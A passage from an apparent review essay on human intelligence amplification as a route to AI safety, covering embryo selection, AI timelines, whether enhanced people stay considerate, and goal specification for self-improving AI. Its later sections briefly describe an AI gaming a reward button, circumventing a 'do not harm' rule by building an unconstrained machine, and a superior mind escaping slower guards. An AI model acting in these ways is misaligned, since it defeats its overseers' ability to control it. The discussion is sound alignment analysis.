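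Another possibility is to select whole chromosomes. Each parent has two copies of every chromosome and passes on one, usually a mixture of the two. If we ignore the mixing and treat all chromosomes as equally important, always picking the better copy would raise a child's score by roughly 3.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for the best of ten embryos. That would add about 8 IQ points with the twin study's figure for $b$, or 25 with the commercial one. Since this is close to the highest score one couple's child could have, going much further requires using DNA from more people or changing the DNA directly.

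Benson-Tilsen calculated that 10 standard deviations of selection on the score would add at least 50 IQ points. He assumed a score that explains about a ninth of the variation in IQ, so that each standard deviation on the score adds a third of a standard deviation in IQ. With the 0.15 found between the British twins, the same selection would add about 22 points, and with the commercial developers' figure of 0.45, it would add 67. Whether this method produces very bright people or people unlike anyone alive therefore depends on how accurately the score predicts IQ within families.

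The main technical obstacle is growing human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists have grown mouse eggs and sperm this way. Besides the right DNA sequence, eggs and sperm need the right chemical marks, which help control which genes are active. An embryo with the wrong marks may not develop normally. If scientists solved this, the cost of a selection programme could be spread across many children. Shulman and Bostrom warned that those children would be less closely related to the parents raising them, and that the programme would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

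A less visible danger is that nobody grows up between rounds. Farmers see every generation of animals they breed and can stop if something goes wrong. With ten rounds in a laboratory, any harm would first appear in the child born after the last one.

### Editing embryos and adults

Germline editing changes genetic variants in an embryo, or in the cells that will become eggs or sperm, so that the child and later descendants inherit the change. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. He had tried to change one gene, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of variants.

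By a rough calculation, each genetic variant has only a small effect on IQ. Suppose that half of all copies of a chromosome carry a helpful variant, and that the variant explains one ten-thousandth of the variance in IQ, which is 225. If each copy of the variant adds $a$ points, then $a^2/2 = 225/10{,}000$, so $a$ is about 0.2. Gaining 20 points would take nearly a hundred edits, each adding one copy of such a variant.

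Each edit would also have to change the right variant. Polygenic scores often rely on markers that have no effect themselves but are usually inherited with the variant that does. Selection still works, because it picks the whole stretch of DNA, but editing the marker alone would do nothing.

Editing tools can also damage DNA. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, a hundred edits would have about a 63 per cent chance of causing it. It would be safer to edit stem cells in a dish, test them after each change and keep only the undamaged ones. But turning those cells into a healthy child involves the same problem with chemical marks as repeated selection. Large gains from selection and from editing therefore depend on mostly the same missing technology.

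Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but a doctor would have to get editing molecules into billions of brain cells, past the skull and the barrier that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. Many cells would receive no edits. Some of the genes act during early development, so changing them later would have little effect. If the edits reached half the cells, and half the effect depended on having the edits during childhood, a set of changes worth 20 IQ points in an embryo might be worth 5 in an adult. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points, but no experiment on people supports a figure that large.

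In *FAQ*, his reply to people who think AI will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement to matter, Benson-Tilsen gives another reason to prefer embryos to adults. A developing brain compensates for small disturbances and keeps its structure sound. Much of this process has ended by adulthood, so a change that a fetus could absorb might harm an adult.

### If it is an improvement, why has it not evolved?

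Evolution produced the human brain, which is far more complex than anything engineers have built, so any proposal to improve it deserves suspicion. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore ask anyone proposing an enhancement to explain why humans have not already evolved that way. They call this test the evolutionary optimality challenge and describe three kinds of acceptable answer.

Conditions have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns it uses 60 per cent. Our ancestors were often short of food, and their babies' heads had to fit through the birth canal. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can perform caesareans. The benefits of a little more brain growth before birth might therefore outweigh the harms today, even though they might not have for hunter-gatherers.

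A second answer is that natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, and these can differ from the traits people want. A trait that made people better at mathematics but left them with fewer children would tend to disappear, even if most parents would be glad to give it to a child.

Finally, people may have tools that evolution lacked. Natural selection can't plan several steps ahead or compare a thousand genomes before choosing one. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this answer, because evolution has often produced by simple means results that scientists still can't match with advanced tools.

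Drugs that increase mental energy pass the test fairly easily if their only downside is burning more calories. Drugs that reduce sleep are more doubtful, because sleep has other functions that scientists do not fully understand. A drug that passes the test can still be unsafe, because it can have side effects unrelated to the reason for taking it.

Most variants that raise intelligence could have stayed rare without being harmful. A variant that adds a fifth of an IQ point affects survival so little that chance can keep it rare for thousands of generations. Selection on polygenic scores also uses variants that healthy people already carry, which is safer than inventing new ones. But some variants that slightly lower intelligence may persist because they protect against disease, and selecting against them would remove that protection.

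The developers of the commercial score looked for such hidden harms in 19 common diseases and mostly did not find them. Among siblings, higher scores went with lower estimated risks of all five heart and metabolic diseases they examined, although only the result for high blood pressure passed their strictest statistical test. This is fairly reassuring about ordinary differences between people, but much less so about children with scores far above anyone's in the data. Side effects on character may also be harder to detect than disease.

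### Beyond the present human range

There is plenty of genetic variation left to use. Imagine that 10,000 variants affect intelligence, all equally, and that half of all chromosomes carry the helpful version of each one. Everyone has two copies of each variant, so an average person has 10,000 helpful copies out of a possible 20,000. The standard deviation is about 71 copies. Someone seven standard deviations above average on this count would have about 10,500, which is still only slightly more than half. (Their IQ would be less extreme than the count, because genes explain only part of the variation.)

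Animal breeding confirms that selection can go far beyond the original range, so the breeder in the comparison with the 747 could get a much bigger bird. At eight weeks old, modern meat chickens weigh more than four times as much as a 1950s breed, but they often have leg and heart problems.

The evidence for intelligence does not extend nearly as far. The twin study found no sign that polygenic scores become less accurate at the high or low end. But it typically had intelligence results for only about 2,200 unrelated people at any one age, of whom about three should have polygenic scores more than three standard deviations above average, so it cannot show whether the relationship holds at seven standard deviations. Variants that help separately might interfere with one another when one person carries hundreds more of them than usual. A larger brain would also need more energy and a skull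 large enough to hold it.

The tests that researchers use to build the scores are a problem too. The commercial developers focused on a 13-question reasoning test that takes a few minutes. It can separate average people from bright ones, but two people who answer every question correctly get the same result even if one is far more able. A score built on such tests may miss whatever distinguishes an exceptional scientist from someone who is very good at tests. An IQ of 200 has no clear meaning because it corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, and too few people are alive to calibrate a test at that level.

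If laboratory-grown eggs and sperm become safe, I see no strong biological reason why selection could not produce many people near the top of the present range, since humans with such abilities already exist. Benson-Tilsen's target is far more speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares want people one or two steps beyond Einstein, which is just beyond what the evidence covers. Large numbers of enhanced people might partly make up for falling short of these targets. Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement on a large scale because wisdom, creativity and persistence may be harder to raise than intelligence, so a project would have to rely on some of its many clever people having those traits by chance.

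### Twenty years of growing up

A child conceived through embryo selection at the start of 2027 would turn 20 in late 2047 and might finish research training a few years later. Repeated selection would take longer. If we assume that scientists could safely use laboratory-grown eggs and sperm in 2035, and that they then spent five years on selection, the first children would be born around 2041 and turn 25 in 2066.

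Some AI forecasts leave no time for this. Jurkovic suggests early 2028 as the median date for superintelligence, when a child conceived at the start of 2027 would be a few months old. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would increase 32-fold in less than two years, roughly the time needed for a cycle of IVF, a pregnancy and the baby's first year.

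The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of accurate predictions, expected it in 2047. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

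Even on these slower forecasts, children from a single round of selection would be starting their careers around when AGI arrived. Children from repeated selection would probably come too late. AI could become dangerous before it meets such a demanding definition of AGI, so the real deadline may be earlier.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that enhancing adults would be faster than genetic enhancement without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive, while someone testing a new brain treatment might wait a year for one result. Animals are little help, because researchers have no good way to measure the animal equivalent of human intelligence. If finding an effective method took ten consecutive two-year experiments, the research alone would take 20 years, about as long as raising a child. Genetic enhancement can also draw on investment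 in medicine, because clinics would use nearly the same technology to reduce the risk of disease.

### If AI arrives late

Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years, but he thinks people should not be very confident that it will, for example by putting the probability above 80 per cent. He argues that current AI systems get most of their ability from imitating human work and still lag behind people at learning from few examples and inventing good new concepts. The claim that they lag behind is harder to defend now that AI systems produce original mathematical proofs. However, his case for enhancement does not depend on that claim, because it requires only a modest chance that AGI comes late.

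Let $h$ be the chance each year that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived already. Suppose that enhancement would make the world safe in 50 years, and that extra work now could bring this forward to 40. The benefit is the chance that AGI arrives between those two dates:

$$(1-h)^{40} - (1-h)^{50}$$

Benson-Tilsen calculates this for yearly chances of 5 and 10 per cent. The last two rows of the table extend his calculation to faster forecasts.

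| Yearly chance of AGI | No AGI after 40 years | No AGI after 50 years | Benefit of arriving ten years earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |
| 20% for ten years, then 2% | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1 points |

A constant 20 per cent almost eliminates the benefit. In the last row, AGI is just as likely during the first ten years, but the benefit is still about one percentage point because a first decade without AGI is a sign that building it is harder than people thought. Someone who expects AGI within a few years can therefore still see some value in speeding up enhancement, provided they think they might be badly wrong.

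The table assumes that enhancement, once it arrived, would be certain to make the world safe. If it had only a one in five chance of doing so, the 5.2 percentage points would shrink to about one. Benson-Tilsen thinks even one point is very valuable, and points out that very few people work on enhancement. The third person to work on it may achieve more than the three-thousandth person to work on AI safety. This is a good argument for funding some research on enhancement, but not for relying on it.

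The case for enhancement becomes much stronger if governments halt AI development. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) presents enhancement as a way out of the danger after people have delayed AGI, even if the delay is unstable. Benson-Tilsen argues in the *FAQ* that if enhancement is the only lasting solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending a halt by a year. This follows from the earlier condition on the length of a halt, $E + W_e \le H$, because taking a year off $E$ has the same effect as adding a year to $H$.

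It also means that research on enhancement should start before a halt does. Suppose developing a method takes 15 years, raising and training the children takes 25, and their work on alignment takes 20. Governments would have to maintain the halt for 60 years if the research started at the same time, but only 45 if the method were ready beforehand.

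## Whether amplified humans would stay considerate

Enhanced researchers could take over the alignment problem after a halt of 45 or 60 years, but they would be another danger if they cared little about everyone else. Enhancement might damage people's concern for others, or it might leave their character unchanged but give them enough power for ordinary human faults to become catastrophic.

### Evolved minds

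Vinge doubted that amplification would be safe, mainly because millions of years of evolution have left humans inclined to treat competition as a matter of life and death. He thought much of this deadliness might be unnecessary today, when losers can copy the winners' methods or join their businesses, but people still have the instinct. He suggested that a creature built from scratch might be much gentler than one based on "fang and talon".

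Evolution also gave people sympathy, guilt and love for their children, which the makers of a new mind would have to build in. Present AI systems don't fit Vinge's description very well, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about conflict.

Vinge also wondered how a mind's sympathies would change as it grew. He thought that a mind of fixed ability could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop. It would have to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could then have with the person it used to be. If it might feel little for its former self, it might feel even less for strangers who never grew. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors, and that knowing their roots would temper any injustice.

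The way people treat animals is probably the closest thing to direct evidence, and it isn't encouraging. Many people love their pets, but the meat industry kills tens of billions of land animals a year for fairly modest benefits. Enhanced people would have much stronger ties to ordinary people than humans have to farm animals, since they would share a language and have ordinary parents and friends. Those ties might hold for someone a little smarter than Einstein, but Vinge was asking about minds that had left humans as far behind as humans have left other animals.

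### The limits within which a brain works

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a change that looks like an improvement to one part of the brain can disrupt the rest, because every part evolved to work with the others as they are now.

Yudkowsky's example was Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome are extraordinarily sociable and lack the usual fear of strangers. They often speak early and in complex sentences, but some never learn basic arithmetic. Yudkowsky relied on an explanation by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. The back of the cerebral cortex, which handles shapes among other things, is unusually small in these people, while the frontal lobes are about the normal size. Signals from the frontal lobes, including those that direct attention to speech and to other people, therefore have less competition and dominate. A change in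 the relative size of the frontal lobes, without any growth, seems to have produced a different character.

The frontal cortex grew relative to the rest of the brain during human evolution, so enlarging it further might seem like a way to make people smarter still. If Deacon is right, doing so might also change whom they trust and what they care about.

The example shows less about enhancement than Yudkowsky needed. Williams syndrome results from losing genes, and Deacon's explanation is only a hypothesis. One reader suggested that people with the syndrome become good at talking because it is the one skill they can practise, but accepted that this does not explain why they don't fear strangers. The syndrome also makes people friendlier, so it gives no reason to think that unbalanced brains tend to become callous.

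Yudkowsky argued more broadly, as he had in 2006, that a brain tolerates only a narrow range of conditions. Another reader objected that biological systems usually tolerate moderate changes in their chemistry, and added that a system that resists disturbance will also resist deliberate improvement. People who recover abilities after brain injuries are further evidence that the brain can adapt. It might cope well with one or two changes, but Yudkowsky feared that each change would use up some of its tolerance, and that there might be none left by the sixth.

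If amplification drove someone mad, other people would probably notice eventually. Value drift might be harder to see, because a person's goals could shift slightly with each change in their emotional balance. Testing every change on a copy, if emulation made that possible, would miss any problem that took years to develop. A critic replied that people's values change throughout their lives anyway, and they are usually glad of it. But people judge the change by the values they have afterwards, so someone who had lost all concern for others would probably be satisfied too.

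Yudkowsky did not think this settled the choice between the two routes. He thought enhancement had some chance of succeeding by trial and error, whereas building a friendly AI required exact knowledge. But he expected a failed AI mostly to kill people, while a failed enhancement might produce insane rulers who kept people alive to suffer. He described this as his current understanding.

### Ten changes and fifty

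Suppose each change has a 95 per cent chance of leaving a person's character intact, and that the changes are independent of one another. The chance that character survives $n$ changes is

$$P_n = 0.95^n$$

This gives 60 per cent after ten changes and 8 per cent after fifty.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk from each change is independent of the others. If Yudkowsky is right that each change makes the next one riskier, fewer people would come through intact. For example, if the chance of coming through a change intact starts at 95 per cent and falls by one percentage point with each change, only 37 per cent of people would come through ten changes intact.

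The chance that character survives could also be much higher. The 5 per cent might represent doubt about whether the whole method harms character, in which case either all the changes are harmful or none are, and fifty are as safe as one. Doctors might also detect and reverse some of the damage. If they reversed four bad changes in every five, the remaining risk would be 1 per cent per change, and character would survive fifty changes 60 per cent of the time.

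The formula applies to changes that are new to the brain, such as added tissue, a drug nobody has taken before or an edit to an emulation. It does not apply to individual genetic variants. Two ordinary sisters differ in a vast number of them, and nobody thinks each difference carries a 5 per cent risk of ruining one sister's character.

### The same brain, a little smarter

Yudkowsky is now much less worried, at least about modest enhancement. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, he and Soares argue that augmented humans pose no major "human alignment" problem, because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest humans alive already share other people's basic prosocial motives. An AI may have very different motives even if it sounds human, but they see no particular reason to expect this of modestly smarter people.

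Yudkowsky and Soares do not really contradict the 2009 argument, because they ask for far less. In 2009 Yudkowsky was discussing people who wanted to become a hundred times as smart, or to keep upgrading themselves without limit. The researchers he and Soares have in mind only have to become smart enough to solve alignment, not keep their minds intact while growing millions of times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares do accept that any group of people has conflicting incentives, and that this matters more when the group is building a superintelligence.

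How much reassurance this gives depends on the method.

| Method | What would be new about the person | How well the argument applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One round of embryo selection | Nothing, since a sibling could have had the same genes by chance | Very well |
| Many rounds of selection | Familiar variants in a combination that nobody has had | Fairly well at first, less well with each round |
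| Drugs or editing in adults | A change to a brain that is already working | Uncertain, though friends and doctors can compare before and after |
| Editing an emulation | Possibly anything | Hardly at all |

The case that amplified humans would stay considerate is strongest for selection within the normal range. A child with an IQ of 150 is not a new kind of mind, and society has long experience of such people, good and bad. Yudkowsky and Soares want people one or two steps beyond Einstein, who would fall in the second or third row. Benson-Tilsen has suggested a drug that would give adults back a child's ability to learn. Children learn attitudes as well as skills, so the drug might also make adults easier to corrupt.

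Bostrom's doubt about emulations, that human nature is not a very high standard, also applies to amplified humans. If enhancement preserves character perfectly, it preserves bad character too, so the argument that amplified humans would stay considerate depends on choosing the right people.

### Intelligence and cooperation

Economists have tested whether more intelligent people treat one another better. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) ran experiments with 792 people, mostly students who had never studied game theory. Everyone first took a test of abstract reasoning. For the main comparison, the experimenters split people into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them why, and each person played games only against others in the same group.

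One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got 48 points, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance that the same two people would play again, and when a pair finished, everyone got a new partner.

The higher- and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. By the end, the higher-scoring groups cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the lower-scoring groups about 40 per cent. But the more intelligent players were not kinder. Both groups gave similar answers when the experimenters asked whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. The lower-scoring players were more likely to break off successful cooperation for two extra points, while the higher-scoring players were at least as ready to punish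 a partner who defected. When the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, the higher-scoring groups usually did no better than the lower-scoring ones.

A little algebra shows why the difference between kindness and foresight matters. Let $\delta$ be the chance of another round. A player who defects gains 2 points now. If the partner retaliates by defecting from then on, the player loses 23 points in each later round, and there will be $\delta/(1-\delta)$ of those on average. Cooperation therefore pays when

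$$23 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} > 2$$

With $\delta = 0.75$ the left side is 69, so an intelligent and completely selfish player would cooperate with a partner who is willing to retaliate. If the partner cannot retaliate, the left side is zero, and the selfish player takes the extra 2 points every time, even though the partner loses 36. Enhanced people who did not need anyone else would be in much the same position as this player. The experiment gives no reason to think that intelligence alone would make them considerate.

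Mixed groups are closer to a society in which only some people are enhanced. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had 214 people play the same game, half in groups separated by test score and half in mixed groups. Over the first 20 games, lower-scoring players in separate groups cooperated about 22 per cent less than the mixed groups and earned about 5.6 points less. Higher-scoring players did slightly better in separate groups, but that advantage disappeared in later games. Mixing helped lower-scoring players more than it hurt higher-scoring ones, even though the higher-scoring players used harsher, less forgiving strategies in mixed groups.

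None of these players knew how their partner had scored, whereas people would often know who was enhanced. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested what happens when players do know. In some sessions, players saw their own score and roughly what their partner had scored. Among the 100 people who played the Prisoner's Dilemma, disclosure cut the odds of opening cooperatively with a lower-scoring partner by almost 80 per cent, or about 12.5 percentage points. The effect grew with the gap in scores. Lower-scoring players changed their behaviour less and lost about 2.3 points in opening rounds as a result.

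Lambrecht and colleagues think the higher scorers did not trust their partners to understand the game, which is different from not caring about them. Such distrust could still be bad for ordinary people, since someone who thinks others are incompetent may stop treating them as equals.

In a second game, the players had to agree on one of two outcomes or both get nothing. One outcome paid the first player 48 and the second 25, and the other reversed the amounts. When the scores were visible, higher scorers insisted on their preferred outcome about 6 percentage points more often. They didn't get it more often, but their partners got theirs less often. When the smaller payment fell to 12, the higher scorers tended to give way instead, so knowing that they were the more able player did not make people consistently domineering.

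The most important limitation is the range of ability. In the 2022 experiment, the "higher-intelligence" players had IQs between 102 and 127. They also played for only a few euros, under rules they could not change. Their behaviour is some evidence of how bright students treat other students, but it is no evidence of how a person with an IQ of 205 would treat everyone else.

### What comes along with the genes

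Selecting embryos for intelligence could unintentionally change the character of the people they become, because many genetic variants affect more than one trait. Geneticists measure the overlap between two traits with the genetic correlation, $r_g$, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the variants that raise one trait tend to raise the other, and negative if they tend to lower it. When selection moves the first trait's genetic value by $k$ standard deviations, it moves the second trait's by about $r_g k$ standard deviations.

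The evidence on violence and antisocial behaviour is mostly reassuring. *Genetic association study of childhood aggression across raters, instruments, and age* lists childhood IQ among the traits with the largest negative genetic correlations with aggression. *The Genetic and Neural Substrates of Externalizing Behavior* reports a genetic correlation of −0.34 between disruptive behaviour and educational attainment. Variants that help people through school therefore tend to go with less disruptive behaviour. Some of this overlap may come from family background, which is also why polygenic scores predict intelligence less well within families.

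Mental illness is more complicated. *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* separates fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which is what they have learned. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder had negative genetic correlations with fluid ability, but slightly positive ones (0.11 to 0.15) with crystallised ability and with the non-cognitive traits that help people in education. A clinic that ranked embryos by a reasoning score might therefore slightly reduce the risk of schizophrenia, while one that ranked them by predicted educational attainment might slightly raise it.

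Small correlations like these hardly matter for one round of selection but could matter a great deal for extreme selection. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* reports a correlation of −0.24 between cognitive ability and agreeableness, the personality trait that covers compassion, respect and trust. This correlation is between measured traits, so it may not be genetic. If it nevertheless stayed linear up to Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations, the typical person there would be less agreeable than about 95 per cent of people. But by the same extrapolation, the −0.34 correlation with disruptive behaviour implies that this person would be exceptionally well behaved. Neither extrapolation is very reliable, because the data contain no one near seven standard deviations.

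### Power and concern for others

Enhanced people would probably gain power as well as intelligence, and power might change them even if the enhancement did not. In 2015 a team led by Samuel Bendahan published two experiments in which some people became leaders and decided how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers or more options to choose from.

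The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. People who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This is a problem for any plan that relies on selecting visibly altruistic people, because the selectors can usually observe candidates only before they have much power.

The sums were small, and a laboratory leader, unlike many people with real power, has no reputation to lose and no colleagues to object. The results still suggest that someone can pass every test of character while powerless and behave worse after gaining power, without any change to their brain.

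### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement would be dangerous without moral enhancement, by which they meant strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice, if necessary by drugs or genetic methods. They started from the fact that it is generally easier to do harm than good. One person with a gun can kill many people in a few minutes but can rarely save as many. As knowledge spreads, more people become able to cause enormous harm, which could happen even if only a few of them wanted it.

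Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would kill everyone if they could. In a population of eight billion, that is 8,000 people. If one person in 100,000 is clever enough to do it, and cleverness is unrelated to malice, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.08. If enhancement makes one person in a thousand clever enough, the number rises to 8. To offset this, moral enhancement would have to make malicious people a hundred times rarer. Offering it to volunteers would achieve little, because the people who most need it are the least likely to come forward. Persson and Savulescu concluded that a safe and effective method of moral enhancement should be compulsory.

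The bioethicist John Harris objected that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong. He argued that being good has value partly because people could have chosen otherwise. Persson and Savulescu replied that a morally enhanced person would be no less free than someone who is naturally kind. Kind people can do wrong, but they see good reasons not to. This reply seems good for a treatment that strengthens sympathy, but much weaker for one that makes certain choices impossible.

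Harris also thought that cognitive enhancement was the best kind of moral enhancement, because much bad behaviour rests on false beliefs that clearer thinking can correct, such as the belief that another race is inferior. He considered changing emotions cruder, because the same strong aversion can support either racism or a justified hatred of cruelty. He added that delaying cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready would also delay discoveries that could save people from other dangers.

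The experiments on cooperation partly support Harris. Clearer thinking did lead people to cooperate, but by showing them that it was in their own interest. Reasoning can correct someone who mistreats a group because of a false belief about it, but it may not change someone who understands that other people will suffer and doesn't mind. Persson and Savulescu therefore seem right that intelligence is not enough, but nobody has a moral enhancement that works. They pointed to early evidence that the hormone oxytocin increases trust, which later experiments have had trouble reproducing. Trusting people are also not necessarily fair-minded, and a bad leader may find them easier to use.

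Their argument also applies more to a whole population than to a research project. A project that enhanced a thousand adults could reject anyone with a history of cruelty, which no government can do with its citizens. If the methods later became available to everyone, the numbers above would apply again.

### Safeguards

The most common proposal is to enhance people in small steps and check them after each one. This would catch large, sudden changes of character, but it might miss gradual drift. Suppose each step reduces someone's concern for others by 7 per cent, too little for any test to detect. After ten steps they would have lost more than half of it. Examiners could address this by comparing people with their original selves instead of with how they were at the previous step. But if the examiners have gone through the same steps, their own standards may have drifted too. With embryos,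 each check on adult character also takes about twenty years, so a series of small steps would take longer than the plan allows.

Competition could defeat this safeguard altogether. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* compares the danger to an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The strands no longer needed to infect anything, so the ones that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, they had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Sotala fears that people who can edit their own minds will face similar pressure to make small, tempting changes that eventually discard whatever doesn't help them compete. Anyone who stopped to check their values would fall behind those who didn't. This is mainly a danger for people who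 can modify themselves freely and quickly, since embryo selection changes too little in each generation for it to happen soon.

Enhancing many people at once would mean that no single person had an overwhelming advantage, and the decent majority could restrain the rest. But a larger group would also be more likely to include someone dangerous. If one enhanced person in a thousand became dangerous, a project with ten members would have about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a project with a thousand members would have a 63 per cent chance. Enhancing more people therefore helps only if the others can stop a dangerous member before that person does something irreversible. It helps less if everyone received the same treatment, because a hidden flaw in the treatment could affect the majority as well.

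Parents or clinics could select embryos for kindness as well as intelligence. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, review twin studies in which genes account for about 30 to 60 per cent of the variation in personality. The common variants that geneticists can measure account for only about 10 per cent. Even with a score that captured all of that 10 per cent, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise agreeableness by only about a third of a standard deviation. Present scores would do much worse. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* found only three places in the genome with a clear link to agreeableness. Selecting for two unrelated traits at once also reduces the gain in each, to about 70 per cent if they count equally. And agreeable people are not always considerate in the sense that matters here, because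 somebody who dislikes conflict may go along with a project that they ought to stop.

An ordinary upbringing might do more, since a child who grows up in a normal family and attends a normal school will have unenhanced friends and relatives. Yet the twin and adoption studies reviewed by Schwaba and colleagues find that growing up in the same household typically does not make people more alike in personality. Parents therefore seem to have little control over whether a child becomes kind. The studies mostly compare ordinary homes, so they do not show that a child could grow up just as well in a laboratory or an elite academy. They do suggest that placing children with especially good parents would not guarantee that they turn out unusually good.

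Outside checks would let ordinary people inspect the enhanced researchers' work, cut off their funding and remove them from their posts. This keeps retaliation possible, which addresses the weakness that the Prisoner's Dilemma exposes. Such checks should work reasonably well for people slightly beyond the present human range, whom courts and auditors could restrain much as they restrain brilliant people now. They would fail against much more capable minds. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find a way out.

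Inspectors also need to know who is enhanced. Lambrecht and colleagues found that making ability visible reduced cooperation, most of all between people with very different scores. Keeping enhancement secret might avoid some mistrust, but then nobody outside the project could check on it.

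## Whether a self-improving AI can be given good goals and keep them

A friendly AI is supposed to need no guards because it would already want the right things. To build one, programmers would have to decide what it should value, get it to value that, and make sure it still did after rewriting itself many times. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that keeping a well-specified goal stable was relatively straightforward in theory. He thought that choosing a good goal was harder, and that designing one that did not automatically wipe out humanity was hardest. For example, an AI rewarded through a button might fill the solar system with machinery for registering rewards, and one trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiling faces.

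### Why simple rules fail

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an unstoppable genie that gives someone fifty years to write down a consistent set of moral principles, then enforces them throughout the universe, exactly as written and for ever. If the principles tell it to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating a single moment. If they tell it to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. Because people's desires conflict, a genie told to satisfy them might find it easiest to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

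Adding a rule such as "do not harm humans" doesn't help much. If the rule is part of the AI's goal, somebody has to define "harm" and "human", and sometimes every available action harms someone. If the rule is separate from the goal, the AI has a reason to get around it, perhaps by building another machine without it.

Programmers could instead let the AI learn from examples. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well, but then someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so it had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be a legend, but any set of examples fits more than one rule, and a superintelligence would create situations unlike any of the examples.

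People are also unreliable guides to their own values. In one experiment, men chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice and went on to explain why they preferred the face they had rejected.

All this counts heavily against an AI that maximises a formula, but less against one that interprets requests as a sensible person would, which language models now do fairly well. Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that a goal system must be explicit to be safe, but AI companies have mostly relied on training instead.

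### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a method for finding the answer instead of the answer itself. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction but not give him what he wanted. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred wants in this fuller sense.

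Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Each condition deals with a different kind of mistake:

- Knowing more corrects errors of fact, such as Fred's guess about the box.
- Thinking faster covers thinking longer and better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week of thought.
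- Being more the people we wished we were allows for desires that people would rather not have. Fred may say that he wants to kill Steve to protect others when he really just hates him. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan once he hated Steve less, the murder is not part of his volition.
- Growing up together matters because people form their values in company. A prediction of how each person would develop alone in a padded cell would leave that out.

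The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and three quantities would limit how far it could go. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. "Muddle" is how much those wishes contradict each other, as when a person would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as they are now.

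All three should make the AI more reluctant to act, but much less reluctant to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If the predictions became too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down, so that the attempt failed visibly and safely.

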